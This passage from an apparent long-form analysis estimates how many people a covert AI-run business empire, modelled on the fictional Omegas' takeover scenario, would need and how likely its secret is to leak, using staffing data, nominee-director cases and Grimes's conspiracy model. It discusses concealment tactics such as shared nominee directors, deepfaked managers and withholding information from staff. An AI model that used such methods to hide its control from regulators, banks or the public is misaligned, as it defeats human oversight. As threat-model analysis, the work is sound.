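Jane Street, a trading firm that became rich before the present generation of AI, needs slightly fewer people for its revenue than Midjourney, one of the lean AI companies. Klarna, an older company, cut its staff by more than a third in two years and publicly credited AI for much of the reduction. It still needed 121 people per $100 million of revenue, and in 2025 it began recruiting human customer-service agents again because service quality had suffered.

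Tether, which issues a digital currency pegged to the dollar, is an even leaner example, though its business has little to do with AI. It reported more than $13 billion in profit for 2024 with at most a couple of hundred employees, or one or two per $100 million of profit. Its money comes largely from interest on the reserves behind the currency. A covert enterprise that was already rich could live off investments in much the same way, but it would first have to earn the capital.

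### Staff for three kinds of covert business

The enterprise's AI would presumably be better than anything these companies had, so its businesses could run with fewer people. Any figure for how many fewer is a guess, and the share of jobs that AI can take over depends heavily on what the business does.

For online services and trading, a reasonable assumption is that AI replaces two-thirds of the staff. That is more than the DeepMind figure would support today. The remaining staff would handle payments, complaints and the dealings with banks and regulators that require a human.

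Businesses that sell through human contact would replace a much smaller share of their staff. At Andon Market, AI replaced the manager but not the clerks. About 95% of Starbucks' American employees work in its cafés. Even replacing one employee in five with AI would mean replacing most of the office staff and some of the on-site managers.

In factories, laboratories and data centres, AI could do much of the design, planning and analysis while people maintained the machines and handled the materials. We assume that AI replaces half the staff in these workplaces. Capable robots could reduce the number of staff further, although somebody would have to build and repair them.

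The next table applies these shares to the companies above. The middle estimate starts from the middle company in each group (Netflix, Walmart and Eli Lilly). The low and high estimates start from the companies with the fewest and the most employees relative to their revenue.

| Kind of business | Assumed share of jobs AI replaces | Lowest estimate per $100 million | Middle estimate | Highest estimate |
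|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online services and trading | Two-thirds | 5 | 12 | 40 |
| Sales through human contact | One-fifth | 105 | 250 | 800 |
| Factories, laboratories and data centres | Half | 35 | 50 | 95 |

A reader who thinks AI would replace nobody can use the figures in the first table unchanged. Either way, a physical business needs several times as many people as an online one. The Omegas' media company takes in $100 million a day after three months, or $36.5 billion a year. It would employ about 4,400 people at the middle estimate and about 1,800 at the lowest. These numbers may be too high for a company that grew so fast, because a software product can gain customers faster than its owner adds staff.

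They are too low in another respect, because they leave out people who work for suppliers. Netflix's employees do not include most of the actors and crews who make its programmes, and Midjourney rents its computing from companies that run their own data centres. A covert enterprise could also keep its payroll small by buying services. The technicians and drivers would then work for suppliers, but they could still notice things about the customer.

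### What staff can notice without being told

Very few of these employees would need to know the secret. What they might notice depends on their job, and someone who packs boxes sees less evidence than someone who reads the accounts.

Never having met a manager in person is not suspicious in itself, since many people work remotely for years. Video calls can also be faked. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video meeting in which every other participant was a deepfake. He had suspected fraud when he received the initial email request, but the familiar faces persuaded him. He discovered the deception when he later checked with head office. A covert AI business would have to keep its simulated managers convincing through years of such checks, while employees talked to each other about their boss.

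Hiding an AI director would be harder at a physical site. Somebody has to let the builders in, speak to the fire inspector and visit an injured worker in hospital. If the director always sends a message instead of coming, staff will start to talk about it. A remote customer-service agent may never have that reason to wonder about the director.

Even junior staff can notice when a business's finances look odd. The employee Pirate Wires interviewed was more troubled by Luna's failure to run the shop profitably than by his colleague's dismissal, and monitors in the shop show its sales to the dollar. A front company might instead have more money than its business explains. A clerk who serves two customers an hour would wonder how the owner can afford new equipment, and a bookkeeper may see large payments from a company that has no obvious reason to make them. Both would probably suspect money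 laundering or a rich investor before they thought of AI. If either reported money laundering to the police, the police could still end up investigating the company.

Of all the clues, the output points most directly to AI. The Omegas' engineers know roughly how long research takes. If 20 colleagues at another site seem to produce a year's worth of designs every week, an engineer may want to meet them. Skilled staff are the most able to recognise this, and the enterprise needs them for drugs and batteries and can replace them only slowly.

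A weaker AI leaves different clues. Luna repeatedly asked a clerk to remove a loose coaster from the floor that was actually a built-in electrical cover, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted on Slashdot. It also forgot its own handbook. A human boss may be careless or confused, but seldom in these ways. As the AI improves, staff will see fewer strange mistakes and more output that is too good for a team of that size.

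Still, ordinary firms by late 2026 use AI to write emails, screen applicants and answer customers, so evidence that a company uses it does not reveal a covert enterprise. An employee who discovers that the regional manager is a program may conclude that the owners want to save on wages. To get closer to the secret, the employee would have to learn that the AI is better than any on the market or that the owners are hiding who they are.

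### When people know that an AI is in charge

The experiments give some evidence of how employees and customers react when they find out, though only in businesses that had no reason to hide it. Nobody seems to have resigned in protest. The employee Pirate Wires interviewed called it the easiest job he had ever had and described his manager as "a damn near non-entity". But according to Ynetnews, employees described reporting to an AI as "nauseating" and "disgusting". Since Andon Labs guaranteed their pay and took responsibility for dismissals, these workers had less to fear from an AI boss than most people would.

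The staff began to use their own judgement. One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that he was almost running the store himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist". He sometimes ignored an instruction to look for something in the back room because it would have left the shop floor unattended. He also called Luna a decent manager and liked its flexibility about time off. Staff like this are useful to an AI-run business because they correct its errors, but they have to understand the business to correct them.

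They also talk about their boss, even without a grievance. The baristas in Stockholm set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf of Mona's strangest purchases, where customers could see it. In San Francisco, a part-time employee talked to a visiting reporter about a colleague's dismissal. None of this broke a promise of secrecy, and a covert enterprise would pay for more discretion. But its staff would still be tempted to talk about a boss that orders 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove.

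Customers were mostly curious. On the day of the *IEEE Spectrum* interview, two people came in during the first hour of the clerk's shift and took free pins and stickers. SFGate's reporter had to buy a soda from Luna by telephone, with the clerk standing beside him, and found it slower than paying a person. The *Wall Street Journal* reporters used what they knew about the AI to get free goods. Customers who discovered that an AI ran a covert business might try the same, and some would post the results online.

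When Andon Market came up on Hacker News, an online forum popular with programmers, most of the comments were sceptical that an AI ran the shop. These readers suspected that people were secretly doing the AI's work, and someone asked for logs that separated its decisions from those of humans. An employee of a covert AI business who claimed that a machine was secretly doing the managers' work might also be disbelieved.

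## Adding up the people

The four roles add up to a headcount:

*total people = core group + directors and signatories + gatekeepers + staff*

A person who fills two roles counts once. A second sum covers only the people who know the secret. For this, each role needs a *witting share*, the fraction of its members who know it:

*people who know = core group + (directors × witting share) + (gatekeepers × witting share) + (staff × witting share)*

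Everyone in the core group knows. Both sums count people at one moment, so they leave out former directors and employees. They also leave out suppliers' employees.

Staff numbers depend mainly on how much the enterprise sells and how much of the work is physical, so splitting one business into ten companies does not require ten times the staff. The number of directors and gatekeepers depends on the number of companies, but one person can serve several. If each of *n* companies needs *d* directors, and each director serves *k* companies, the enterprise needs *n* × *d* ÷ *k* directors. With one director per company, 200 companies need 200 directors if each serves only one company and ten if each serves 20.

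### How many companies one person can serve

Most directors serve only a few companies. In Singapore, 99% of directors hold fewer than ten posts (Ang 2023, *Indranee Rajah to chair inter-ministerial committee*). The exceptions are people who lend their names to companies for a living or because their employer asks them to.

The Center for Public Integrity's *Secrecy for Sale* (2012) described 28 nominee directors who fronted for more than 21,500 companies, an average of nearly 770 each. Panamá América's *Mossack y Fonseca another international scandal* reported that a clerk at Mossack Fonseca, the law firm at the centre of the Panama Papers, appeared in the records of 10,967 companies while earning $900 a month. McDougall (2025), a British business minister, told Parliament that one person was linked to 1,008 active appointments, the most of anyone, and might have more under other names or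 addresses.

The High Court of Singapore's *Public Prosecutor v Zheng Jia* (2025) shows how one person can hold so many posts. Zheng, an accountant, set up or directed 384 companies, mostly for foreign clients who needed a local director. When the work became too much, he hired a man named Er and paid him S$50 a year for each company, plus S$50 when there were documents to sign or a bank account to open. Er became a director of 186 companies. Zheng had told him he didn't need to manage them or check all their transactions. KUNC's *The 38-Year-Old Woman Who Controls More Than 1,200 Companies* (2012) quotes a reporter who found a similar routine on the island of Nevis, where a courier regularly brought a director batches of company papers to sign for cash.

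This works because a nominee who only signs documents has almost nothing to do. A company with a factory would need more of its director's time, because the director would have to deal with inspectors, insurers and injured workers. The estimates below therefore assume that online companies can share directors but that every physical company needs at least one of its own.

National borders also limit sharing. Singapore requires each company to have at least one director who ordinarily lives there, so that regulators can hold someone accountable (Siow, 2026, *Recourse Available for Resident Nominee Directors Unable to Exit Directorships*). By contrast, Tax Policy Associates (2025) found that 17.8% of a random sample of British companies had no local director, which implies about 900,000 such companies.

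A few countries cap how many companies one person may direct. Ireland's *Companies Act 2014* (Law Reform Commission, 2014) generally bars anyone from directing more than 25 private companies at once. A parent company and its subsidiary count as one, but an enterprise could use that rule only by disclosing that the companies belong together. An appointment above the limit is void, according to the Irish parliament's record (Oireachtas, 2024). The Irish registry struggled to spot violations because directors could register under different versions of their names, so since June 2023 it has required each director to give a personal identification number.

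India's *Companies Act, 2013* (Income Tax Department, 2013) allows a person to be a director of up to 20 companies, no more than ten of them public. A director who exceeds the limit faces a daily fine of 2,000 rupees, up to 200,000 rupees in total.

These caps would not stop a large enterprise. Leaving aside exemptions, ten people could direct 200 companies under the Indian limit, and eight could under the Irish one. Singapore considered a cap and dropped it. The minister Indranee Rajah, speaking in a July 2024 parliamentary debate on the *Corporate Service Providers Bill*, called a cap a blunt tool that bad actors could get around, and said it might raise costs because companies would have to find more people. A covert enterprise that had to do this would also have more people who might talk.

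### What a shared director gives away

Investigators and banks treat many of these arrangements as a warning sign. FATF and the Egmont Group's list of signs, drawn from their cases of hidden ownership, includes "mass" nominees, directors whose names appear in other companies' records, and addresses shared by many companies. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Annex 1. Red Flags for Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* repeats the signs about directors and addresses. Singapore's 2024 legislation provides for the registry to publish which directors are nominees, though not whom they act for. Rajah (2024), in *Second Reading Speech by Indranee Rajah*, said that banks and other gatekeepers could use this information to examine companies with many nominees more closely.

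Using a different director for every company would not remove all the signs. The FATF and Egmont Group list also includes companies with no personnel or only one employee. *Over 2,000 shell companies have directors aged 123 years or older* (Morpurgo, 2024) describes a search of 472 million companies by the data firm Moody's, which produced 21 million red flags. Moody's singled out a Chinese textile manufacturer that reported over $2 billion in revenue with a single employee. A very successful AI-run company might also report high revenue with very few employees.

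Sharing directors reduces the number of people who might talk, but each can expose more companies. Suppose 200 companies have one director each, and every director has the same small chance of exposure in a given year. If ten directors served 20 companies each instead, the average number of companies exposed would be the same, because there would be a twentieth as many directors but each could expose 20 times as many companies. Separate directors expose companies one at a time, and each company may look like an ordinary firm with a private owner. With ten shared directors, exposure is rarer, but a single case can show that 20 firms belong together.

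That calculation understates the risk of sharing people between companies, because a shared name can expose a connection without anyone talking. In September 2023 reporters found a Singapore resident listed as director, shareholder and secretary of 185 companies. According to Ang, nine of those companies also listed suspects in Singapore's largest money-laundering case as directors or shareholders. In Naked Capitalism's *At least half of the 21,500 companies revealed* (2012), a blogger used New Zealand's public register to connect just under 11,000 companies to GT Group through 16 nominees. GT Group was the agency whose shell company leased the plane carrying North Korean weapons.

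A professional nominee usually serves many unrelated clients, so a shared director does not prove a shared owner. Only nine of the 185 Singapore companies had a known link to the suspects. But a nominee's other clients also add risk. The Singapore Police Force's *Former Directors Of Corporate Service Provider Jailed For Companies Act Offences* (2025) describes an agency that set up 109 companies in about three months and installed two recruits as their directors. Sixteen of the companies received more than US$14.6 million from fraud victims. If any of the other 93 belonged to an honest client, an agency under criminal investigation would have held that client's file.

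Sharing a law firm or formation agent carries a similar risk, because its files link its clients even if none of its staff understands how. Re:Baltica's *Inside the fall of Mossack Fonseca* recounts how someone copied 11.5 million documents from the Panamanian firm's computers. A thief could take a covert enterprise's files this way without already knowing that the enterprise existed.

### How many of them would know

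Many nominees know very little. Zheng and Er had never met the client behind one of the companies in the case and did not know what the company did. Er knew that he was a director in name only, but not whether the client was acting for someone else. According to ICIJ, a Panamanian firm advertised that its nominees would be "completely ignorant" of what a client's company was doing. The agency with the 109 companies found its two directors through online advertisements for easy income and deliberately told them nothing about the businesses.

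Nominee directors who take payment without knowing what their companies do now face harsher penalties from courts. The High Court of Singapore replaced Zheng's fines with ten months in prison, and its new sentencing framework presumes prison for professional directors who systematically avoid supervising their companies. A careful nominee now has more reason to ask questions, and the enterprise must either give satisfactory answers or find a less careful nominee.

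Other professionals know what they are helping to hide. The Singapore Police Force's *Former Director Of Former Corporate Service Provider Sentenced And Conveyancing Lawyer Charged* (2026) reports a 32-week sentence for Wang Junjie, who ran a company-services firm and sat on two clients' boards. He pleaded guilty to conspiring with one client to give the tax authority false figures, and to failing to act honestly as a director. The client's real accounts could not have supported its claims, so someone had to make up false ones. A covert enterprise with real customers could give a tax inspector true figures, so it would have less need for a professional willing to falsify them.

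The estimates therefore use wide ranges for the witting share:

- **Directors:** none to half. The upper value borrows the share of professional intermediaries that FATF and Egmont Group judged complicit, which is probably too high for a lawful business.
- **Gatekeepers:** none to two for each set of firms, a set being the agent, lawyer, bank, accountant and auditor that serve a company or a group of companies.
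- **Staff:** none to one in a hundred, to allow for people who correct the AI's mistakes or handle its computing. No study gives a figure.

### Three enterprises, line by line

The small enterprise is one online company. The medium one has 20 online companies, four in each of five countries. The large one has 200 companies in ten countries. Each country has 16 online companies and four physical ones, such as factories or data centres.

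Their revenues and the sizes of their core groups are assumptions. The staff figures use the earlier estimates of employees per $100 million of revenue after AI has taken over part of the work.

| Input | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $20 million | $1 billion | $10 billion online, $10 billion physical |
| Core group | 3 to 10 | 5 to 20 | 10 to 50 |
| Directors, low | One | One per country | One per country for the online companies, one for each physical company |
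| Directors, high | Two | Two per company | Two per company |
| Gatekeepers, low | Two people at a bank | One set of five firms per country, two people at each firm | One set per country for the online companies, one for each physical company, two people at each firm |
| Gatekeepers, high | Five firms, three people at each | Five firms for every company, three people at each | Five firms for every company, three people at each |
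| Staff per $100 million | 5 to 40 | 5 to 40 | 5 to 40 online, 35 to 95 physical |

In the medium case, the low estimate has five directors, 50 gatekeepers (two at each firm in five sets of five firms), 50 staff for $1 billion of revenue, and a core group of five, for a total of 110 people. The high estimate gives each of the 20 companies two directors and 15 gatekeepers of its own, which makes 40 directors and 300 gatekeepers. Adding 400 staff and a core group of 20 brings the total to 760.

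The low estimate for the large case has ten directors who each serve 16 online companies, which would comply with both the Irish and Indian caps. The physical companies add 40 directors, 400 gatekeepers and at least 3,500 staff, seven times as many staff as the online companies need for the same revenue.

| Role | Small: total | Small: know | Medium: total | Medium: know | Large: total | Large: know |
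|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core group | 3–10 | 3–10 | 5–20 | 5–20 | 10–50 | 10–50 |
| Directors and signatories | 1–2 | 0–1 | 5–40 | 0–20 | 50–400 | 0–200 |
| Gatekeepers | 2–15 | 0–2 | 50–300 | 0–40 | 500–3,000 | 0–400 |
| Staff | 1–8 | 0 | 50–400 | 0–4 | 4,000–13,500 | 0–135 |
| **All roles** | **7–35** | **3–13** | **110–760** | **5–84** | **4,560–16,950** | **10–785** |

The large enterprise has 200 times as many companies as the small one, but at the low end only about three times as many people know the secret. That low figure depends on the demanding assumption that the secret stays hidden from all of the roughly 4,550 other people who work for the enterprise or serve it, including the directors whose signatures are on its papers and the auditors who read its books.

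The high figures combine unfavorable assumptions for the enterprise, with no shared directors, a large core group and many professionals who know the secret. A real enterprise would probably fall between the low and high figures, though it could also be much bigger than the large case. The Omegas' media company alone soon has nearly twice the revenue assumed here for all 200 companies combined.

### Which input matters most

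The total depends most on the number of staff. In the large case, the high estimate exceeds the low one by 12,390 people, 9,500 of whom are staff. Doubling the revenue would add between 4,000 and 13,500 more staff but would not necessarily require another director.

In the large case, the number of people who know depends most on the number of gatekeepers. They account for 400 of the 775-person difference between the low and high estimates, while directors account for 200 and staff for only 135. In the small case, the number depends most on the size of the core group, which includes nearly everyone who knows.

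Sharing directors and gatekeepers therefore has a much larger effect on the number who know than on the total. If the large enterprise shares them as in the low estimate, while every other input stays high, the total falls by about a sixth, from 16,950 to 14,100, but the number who know falls by about 60%, from 785 to 310. The enterprise would have to weigh this reduction against the trail of shared names.

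Replacing people increases the number who have ever known the secret, even when the headcount stays the same. Siow notes that company-services firms often appoint their own employees as clients' directors, and that the appointment does not end automatically when the employee leaves. A sole resident director may be unable to resign if the owners cannot be reached, and may have to ask a court to wind the company up. That director would have little reason to stay loyal, and the application would put the company's affairs before a judge.

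### Without human directors or site staff

The large enterprise could need fewer people if lawmakers stopped requiring human directors or if robots took over most of the physical work. The table assumes that robots do nine in ten of the jobs in the physical businesses that AI alone would leave to people.

| Large enterprise | Everyone involved | People who know |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 4,560–16,950 | 10–785 |
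| No human directors | 4,510–16,550 | 10–585 |
| Robots in the physical businesses | 1,410–8,400 | 10–700 |
| Both changes | 1,360–8,000 | 10–500 |

Dropping the director barely changes the total, but it could cut the number of people who know the secret by up to 200. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because the Delaware draft and the Argentine bill both keep a human representative, and an American bank would still want to identify someone who runs the company.

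Robots have the opposite effect. They remove thousands of people from the total, but most of those people knew nothing, so the number who know falls by 85 at most.

At the high end, with both changes, 400 of the 500 people who know could be lawyers, bankers and other gatekeepers. To reduce that number, the enterprise would have to use each gatekeeper for more companies or tell them less.

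## How leak risk grows with people and time

In the large enterprise, between 10 and 785 people know the secret. How much that range affects the risk of a leak depends on each person's leak rate and how long they have to keep quiet.

Suppose that everyone who knows has the same leak rate, *p*, and that nobody's decision to talk affects anyone else's. One person then stays silent for a year with probability 1 − p. Two people both stay silent with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and *N* people with probability (1 − p)^N. To last *t* years they have to manage this *t* times in a row, so the chance that somebody talks is:

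*chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)*

If twenty people each have a 1% chance per year of talking, the chance of at least one leak within five years is 63%.

People and years enter the formula only as a product, the number of *person-years*. Twenty people for five years carry the same risk as 100 people for one year. When the risk is small, it is roughly N × t × p, so doubling the number of people roughly doubles it.

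Staff turnover adds person-years, because people who leave still know the secret. If 100 people know at the start and the enterprise replaces ten of them each year, 150 people know after five years. Together they have accumulated about 625 person-years, compared with 500 if nobody had been replaced.

### Grimes's model

The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a similar model to test popular beliefs such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. If a hoax needed hundreds of thousands of people, he reasoned, one of them would have given it away by now. For a group of constant size, his formula is:

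*L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))*

- *L* is the probability that at least one leak has exposed the conspiracy by time *t*.
- *t* is the number of years since it began.
- *N* is the number of conspirators, meaning people who know the secret.
- *p* is the chance per year that one conspirator exposes it, on purpose or by accident.
- *exp* means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets.

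The exponential comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes rare, independent events. If leaks happen φ times a year on average, the probability of no leaks in *t* years is exp(−tφ), so the probability of at least one is 1 − exp(−tφ). The philosopher Ryan Ross works through this derivation in *Can You Keep a Secret?* For φ, Grimes uses 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance that at least one of the *N* people leaks in a given year. He assumes that any leak ends the conspiracy, and he leaves out discovery by outsiders.

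Grimes also lets the number of conspirators change. A secret that needs constant upkeep keeps *N* constant. If the secret concerns a single past event, the people who know it gradually die, and he describes their number with a Gompertz curve, a standard formula for human mortality in which the risk of death rises exponentially with age:

*N(t) = N₀ × exp((α/β)(1 − exp(β(t + a))))*

Here *N₀* is the starting number and *a* is the conspirators' average age at the event. The constants α = 0.0001 and β = 0.085 approximate human mortality. In a third version somebody removes the conspirators, so that half are left after a period *h*:

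*N(t) = N₀ × exp(−λt), where λ = ln 2 ÷ h*

Grimes considers this last version unrealistic, because the killings would themselves be a conspiracy and the survivors would probably panic. So he also tries a version in which *p* rises as people disappear.

In the two shrinking versions, Grimes mistakenly put the changing *N* into a formula that holds only for a constant rate, so the chance of exposure rose and then fell. With 5,000 conspirators, half of them removed every ten years, and a *p* of 0.000005, it peaked at 12% after 14 years. The chance that a secret has been exposed cannot fall over time, because it cannot become secret again once it is out. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a reader comment on the journal's website (nmrqip, 2016), compared the graph to a medical study in which dead patients come back to life.

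Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed this five weeks after publication by adding up the risk over time:

*L = 1 − exp(−∫ (1 − (1 − p)^N(s)) ds), with s running from 0 to t*

In the same example, the chance of exposure now levels off at about 30%. The correction makes little difference for a covert enterprise, because it needs constant upkeep and is more likely to add people than to lose them.

### Three secrets that came out

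To use the formula, Grimes needed a value for *p*, and he took it from three scandals.

| Case | People | Years | Leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00000409 |
| Tuskegee syphilis study | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00000420 |
| FBI forensics scandal | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each secret came out, and solved the formula for *p*. When he was unsure about the number of people or the length of time, he generally chose the larger figure he considered realistic. Both choices make *p* smaller, so the results are meant to err in the conspirators' favor.

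Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed PRISM in 2013. Grimes's figure of 30,000 people is the NSA's entire staff, although he accepts that far fewer would have known about the programme.

In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service observed African-American men with syphilis in Alabama from 1932 and withheld penicillin from them after it proved effective. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, exposed the study in 1972. Grimes could not find historical staff numbers, so he used the service's recent total number of officers. He counted the years from 1947, when he thinks the study became unethical.

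The FBI case concerns unreliable forensic tests that helped convict innocent people. Frederic Whitehurst, who worked in the FBI laboratory, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors starting in 1992 and went public in 1998. At least 26 of the 28 hair analysts had given misleading testimony, but Grimes counted about 500 forensic staff because the problems went beyond hair analysis.

PRISM gave the lowest rate, about four in a million per person per year. Grimes used it as the best case for secrecy in all his main results. The FBI rate is 60 times higher.

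### The leak rate matters more than the formula

The next table applies both formulas to groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 people over five years. The two lower leak rates are rounded from Grimes's best case and his FBI figure. The highest rate, at which one person in a hundred talks each year, is an illustration.

| Leak rate per person per year | Formula | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
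| 0.000004 | Simple | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.000004 | Grimes | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.00025 | Simple | 1.2% | 11.8% | 71.4% |
| 0.00025 | Grimes | 1.2% | 11.6% | 66.9% |
| 0.01 | Simple | 39.5% | 99.3% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | Grimes | 38.0% | 95.8% | 99.3% |

The leak rate affects the result far more than the choice of formula, which never changes it by more than five percentage points. A group of 100 will almost certainly keep its secret at the lowest rate and almost certainly leak it at the highest.

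At the best-case rate, a thousand people would probably keep a secret for much longer than five years. Their risk of a leak is about 4% after ten years and takes more than 700 years to reach 95%. Ross calculates that a group of 100 would take about 7,327 years to reach 95%.

This seems to conflict with Grimes's conclusion that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people "quickly become untenable". The conflict arises because he uses two standards. He calculates when exposure becomes 95% likely for the moon landings and similar theories, but he sets the maximum size of a conspiracy at the number of people who can take part before the risk passes 5%. That gives limits of 2,521 people for five years, 1,257 for ten and 125 for a century. The University of Oxford's *Too many minions spoil the plot*, a press summary of the paper, turned this into a flat rule that a scheme lasting more than a decade must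 involve fewer than 1,000 people. A group that accepted a risk of 10% or 20% could be considerably larger.

The simple formula can also be used to work out how reliable people would have to be. To keep the risk over five years below 10%, a group of ten needs a leak rate of no more than about one in 475 per person per year. The limit is one in 4,750 for a group of 100 and one in 47,500 for a group of 1,000. Ten carefully chosen people might plausibly be reliable enough, but a thousand would have to be a hundred times as reliable on average, and the enterprise could hardly choose that many with the same care.

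### A ceiling in Grimes's formula

The two formulas differ most when the group is large or talkative, because of an error that the correction left in place. The Dutch sceptics' website Kloptdatwel pointed it out in 2016. The Poisson formula should use the average number of leaks per year, which is N × p, but Grimes used the chance of at least one leak, which cannot exceed one. If 1,000 people each have a 1% chance of talking in a year, the average is ten leaks a year, but his formula uses about one.

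As a result, his formula cannot reach a 95% chance of exposure in less than three years, however many people are involved. His estimates for the largest supposed conspiracies are all just above that minimum. A moon-landing hoax with 411,000 participants reaches 95% after 3.68 years, and a suppressed cancer cure with 714,000 reaches it after 3.17. With the correct average, the figures would be about 1.8 years and one year.

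The answer even depends on the unit of time. Counting in weeks and dividing the leak rate by 52 gives about 55 weeks for the cancer cure. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) counts in weeks and finds that a plot among 886,640 drug-company employees would be 95% likely to come out within 45 weeks. Grimes's earlier version, which counted in years, could not have produced that result.

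The mistake makes huge conspiracies look safer than they are, so it does not undermine his case against them. The mistake hardly matters for a group of 100 or fewer at his own leak rates. The simple formula avoids it and is easier to use.

### How many people really knew

The estimates of *p* are much less well supported. Martin Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, notes that Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA employees, including janitors, when the number who knew about PRISM might have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If it was 300, Grimes's method gives a leak rate of about 0.0004, a hundred times his figure.

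The FBI estimate depends just as much on who is assumed to have kept the secret, and for how long. If only the 28 hair analysts knew, the rate is about 0.0044. If all 500 staff had kept the secret since the laboratory opened in 1932, it would be 0.00002, though Grimes rejects this possibility as unrealistic. The two rates differ by a factor of about 200.

Kurtis Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, also objects to the dates. Public Health Service doctors deceived the Tuskegee men from the beginning, so the deception lasted 40 years, not 25. Hagen is right about the ethics, but the longer period lowers the estimate only from 4.2 to about 2.6 in a million, and the headcount affects it far more.

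These cases also may not measure how often conspirators leak. In *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, published in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, Dentith (2019) argues that none of the three secrets was exposed by a conspirator. On this account, Snowden discovered the surveillance as an outsider, Buxtun learned of the syphilis study through his job, and Whitehurst was checking other people's work. Hagen thinks this goes slightly too far, because all three worked in or for the institutions concerned and were better placed than the public to find out.

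If the estimates describe employees who come across a secret and report it, counting an institution's whole staff is more defensible, but *N* should then include the covert AI enterprise's unwitting staff. At the best-case rate, the risk of exposure over five years would be about 18% with 10,000 such people, compared with 0.2% with 100 people who know the secret. The comparison is rough because a clerk in a front company may have much less to discover than a contractor with access to the NSA's files.

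### Talking and being believed

Robbins finds the best-case rate obviously absurd. He writes that if people gave away secrets so rarely, there would be no word for gossip.

But gossip seldom exposes anything. Hagen points out that nobody knows how many secrets people tell a lover, friend or relative, and that these disclosures may go no further or survive only as rumours. Even public warnings can fail. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, said it was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Congress got involved, but little came of his warning. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm to little effect before Snowden, who succeeded because he brought documents.

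The Tuskegee study was barely a secret, since its doctors published their results in medical journals. Buxtun tried several times before he got attention. A separate group that included Bill Jenkins, a Public Health Service employee, sent an editorial to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, but nothing happened.

These episodes contradict Grimes's assumption that any leak is fatal, but the model can accommodate them if *p* is the chance that a person talks multiplied by the chance that outsiders believe the disclosure and act on it. If one person in a hundred talks each year and one in twenty of those disclosures succeeds, the effective leak rate is 0.0005 per person per year. A lawyer who kept the ownership papers would therefore pose a greater risk to a covert enterprise than a clerk with a strange story about the boss.

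### The secrets nobody can count

Grimes studied only secrets that came out, because nobody outside knows about the ones that have held. This is *selection bias*, where the way cases enter the sample influences the result.

Imagine 100 groups of 100 people, where each person has a true leak rate of 0.001 a year. After five years, about 39 of the groups have been exposed. A researcher who sees only those groups finds that their secrets lasted 2.3 years on average, and infers a leak rate of about 0.0044, more than four times the true rate. The correct method divides the number of leaks by the person-years of all 100 groups, including the 61 that were not exposed, but for real conspiracies that total is unknown.

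Selection bias makes *p* too high, while inflated headcounts make it too low. Grimes concedes the first problem but expects the second to outweigh it. He might be right, because if PRISM's true headcount was 300, there would have to be about a hundred similar secrets for every exposed one to bring the rate back down to his figure. But intelligence agencies run many secret operations at once, so that ratio is possible, and three cases are too few to show which error is larger. The economist Richard Tol, commenting on the journal's website, thought there were too few observations to support any conclusion.

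All three cases are also large American public institutions rather than businesses, and two are in law enforcement or intelligence. The NSA vets its staff before they start, and they face prison for revealing secrets, while a front company's accountant may have signed nothing stronger than an employment contract.

### When people leak together

Both formulas assume that each person's chance of leaking is independent of everyone else's. But members of a real group share employers, friends and misfortunes, so a police raid or a missed payment can tempt all of them to leak in the same week.

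If 100 people have an average leak rate of 0.01 per year and act independently, the chance of at least one leak is 63% in a year and 99% in five years. If they instead talk only during a crisis, which comes in one year out of ten, and each person then has a 10% chance of talking, the average leak rate is still 0.01. But the chance of at least one leak falls to about 10% in a year and 41% in five, because the leaks cluster in crisis years and one is enough to expose the secret.

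Under these conditions, cutting the group from 100 to 50 would barely reduce the risk of a leak, because a crisis would still make somebody talk. Avoiding the crisis would reduce it much more. Clustered leaks are also worse for the enterprise, because several people who tell the same story are easier to believe than one.

The models are also memoryless, so a group of constant size faces the same risk in its tenth year as in its first. This is correct if the leak rate is known, but if it is unknown, each year without a leak is evidence that the rate is low. Suppose a group of 100 is equally likely to have a leak rate of 0.0001 or 0.01 per person per year. Five years without a leak raise the probability of the lower rate from 50% to over 99%. A covert enterprise that had survived for five years would therefore probably be safer than a new one of the same size, unless its members' lives or finances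 had changed.

### Whether conspiracies tend to fail

Many scholars treat it as established that conspiracies usually collapse because somebody talks. Hagen, writing in the philosophy journal *Episteme*, examines the four sources that a 2019 research survey cites for this claim. One is about accounting fraud and contains no claim that such frauds tend to fail. In another, Karl Popper argues against the idea that conspirators control everything in society. In the third, the philosopher Brian Keeley doubts that an explosive secret could last long in a modern bureaucracy but offers little evidence. Only Grimes, in the fourth, seriously tries to show that the claim is true.

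Hagen builds on two arguments by the philosopher David Coady. The first is that nobody can say what share of conspiracies fail without knowing how many stay hidden. The second is that a conspiracy can be exposed without having failed, since many need secrecy only until they have achieved their aim. Hagen's example is the propaganda campaign for the Iraq war, which some mainstream sources now accept as a real conspiracy, but too late to make much difference.

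Coady's second argument limits *t*. For 100 people with a leak rate of 0.00025, the risk is about 5% over two years and 39% over 20. A group like the Omegas, who use their wealth to displace governments within several years, would not care whether somebody confessed in year 15. But if an enterprise that only wanted to stay rich had broken the law, it would have to keep the secret for as long as it had something to lose, because courts and tax offices could still pursue its assets after a late exposure.

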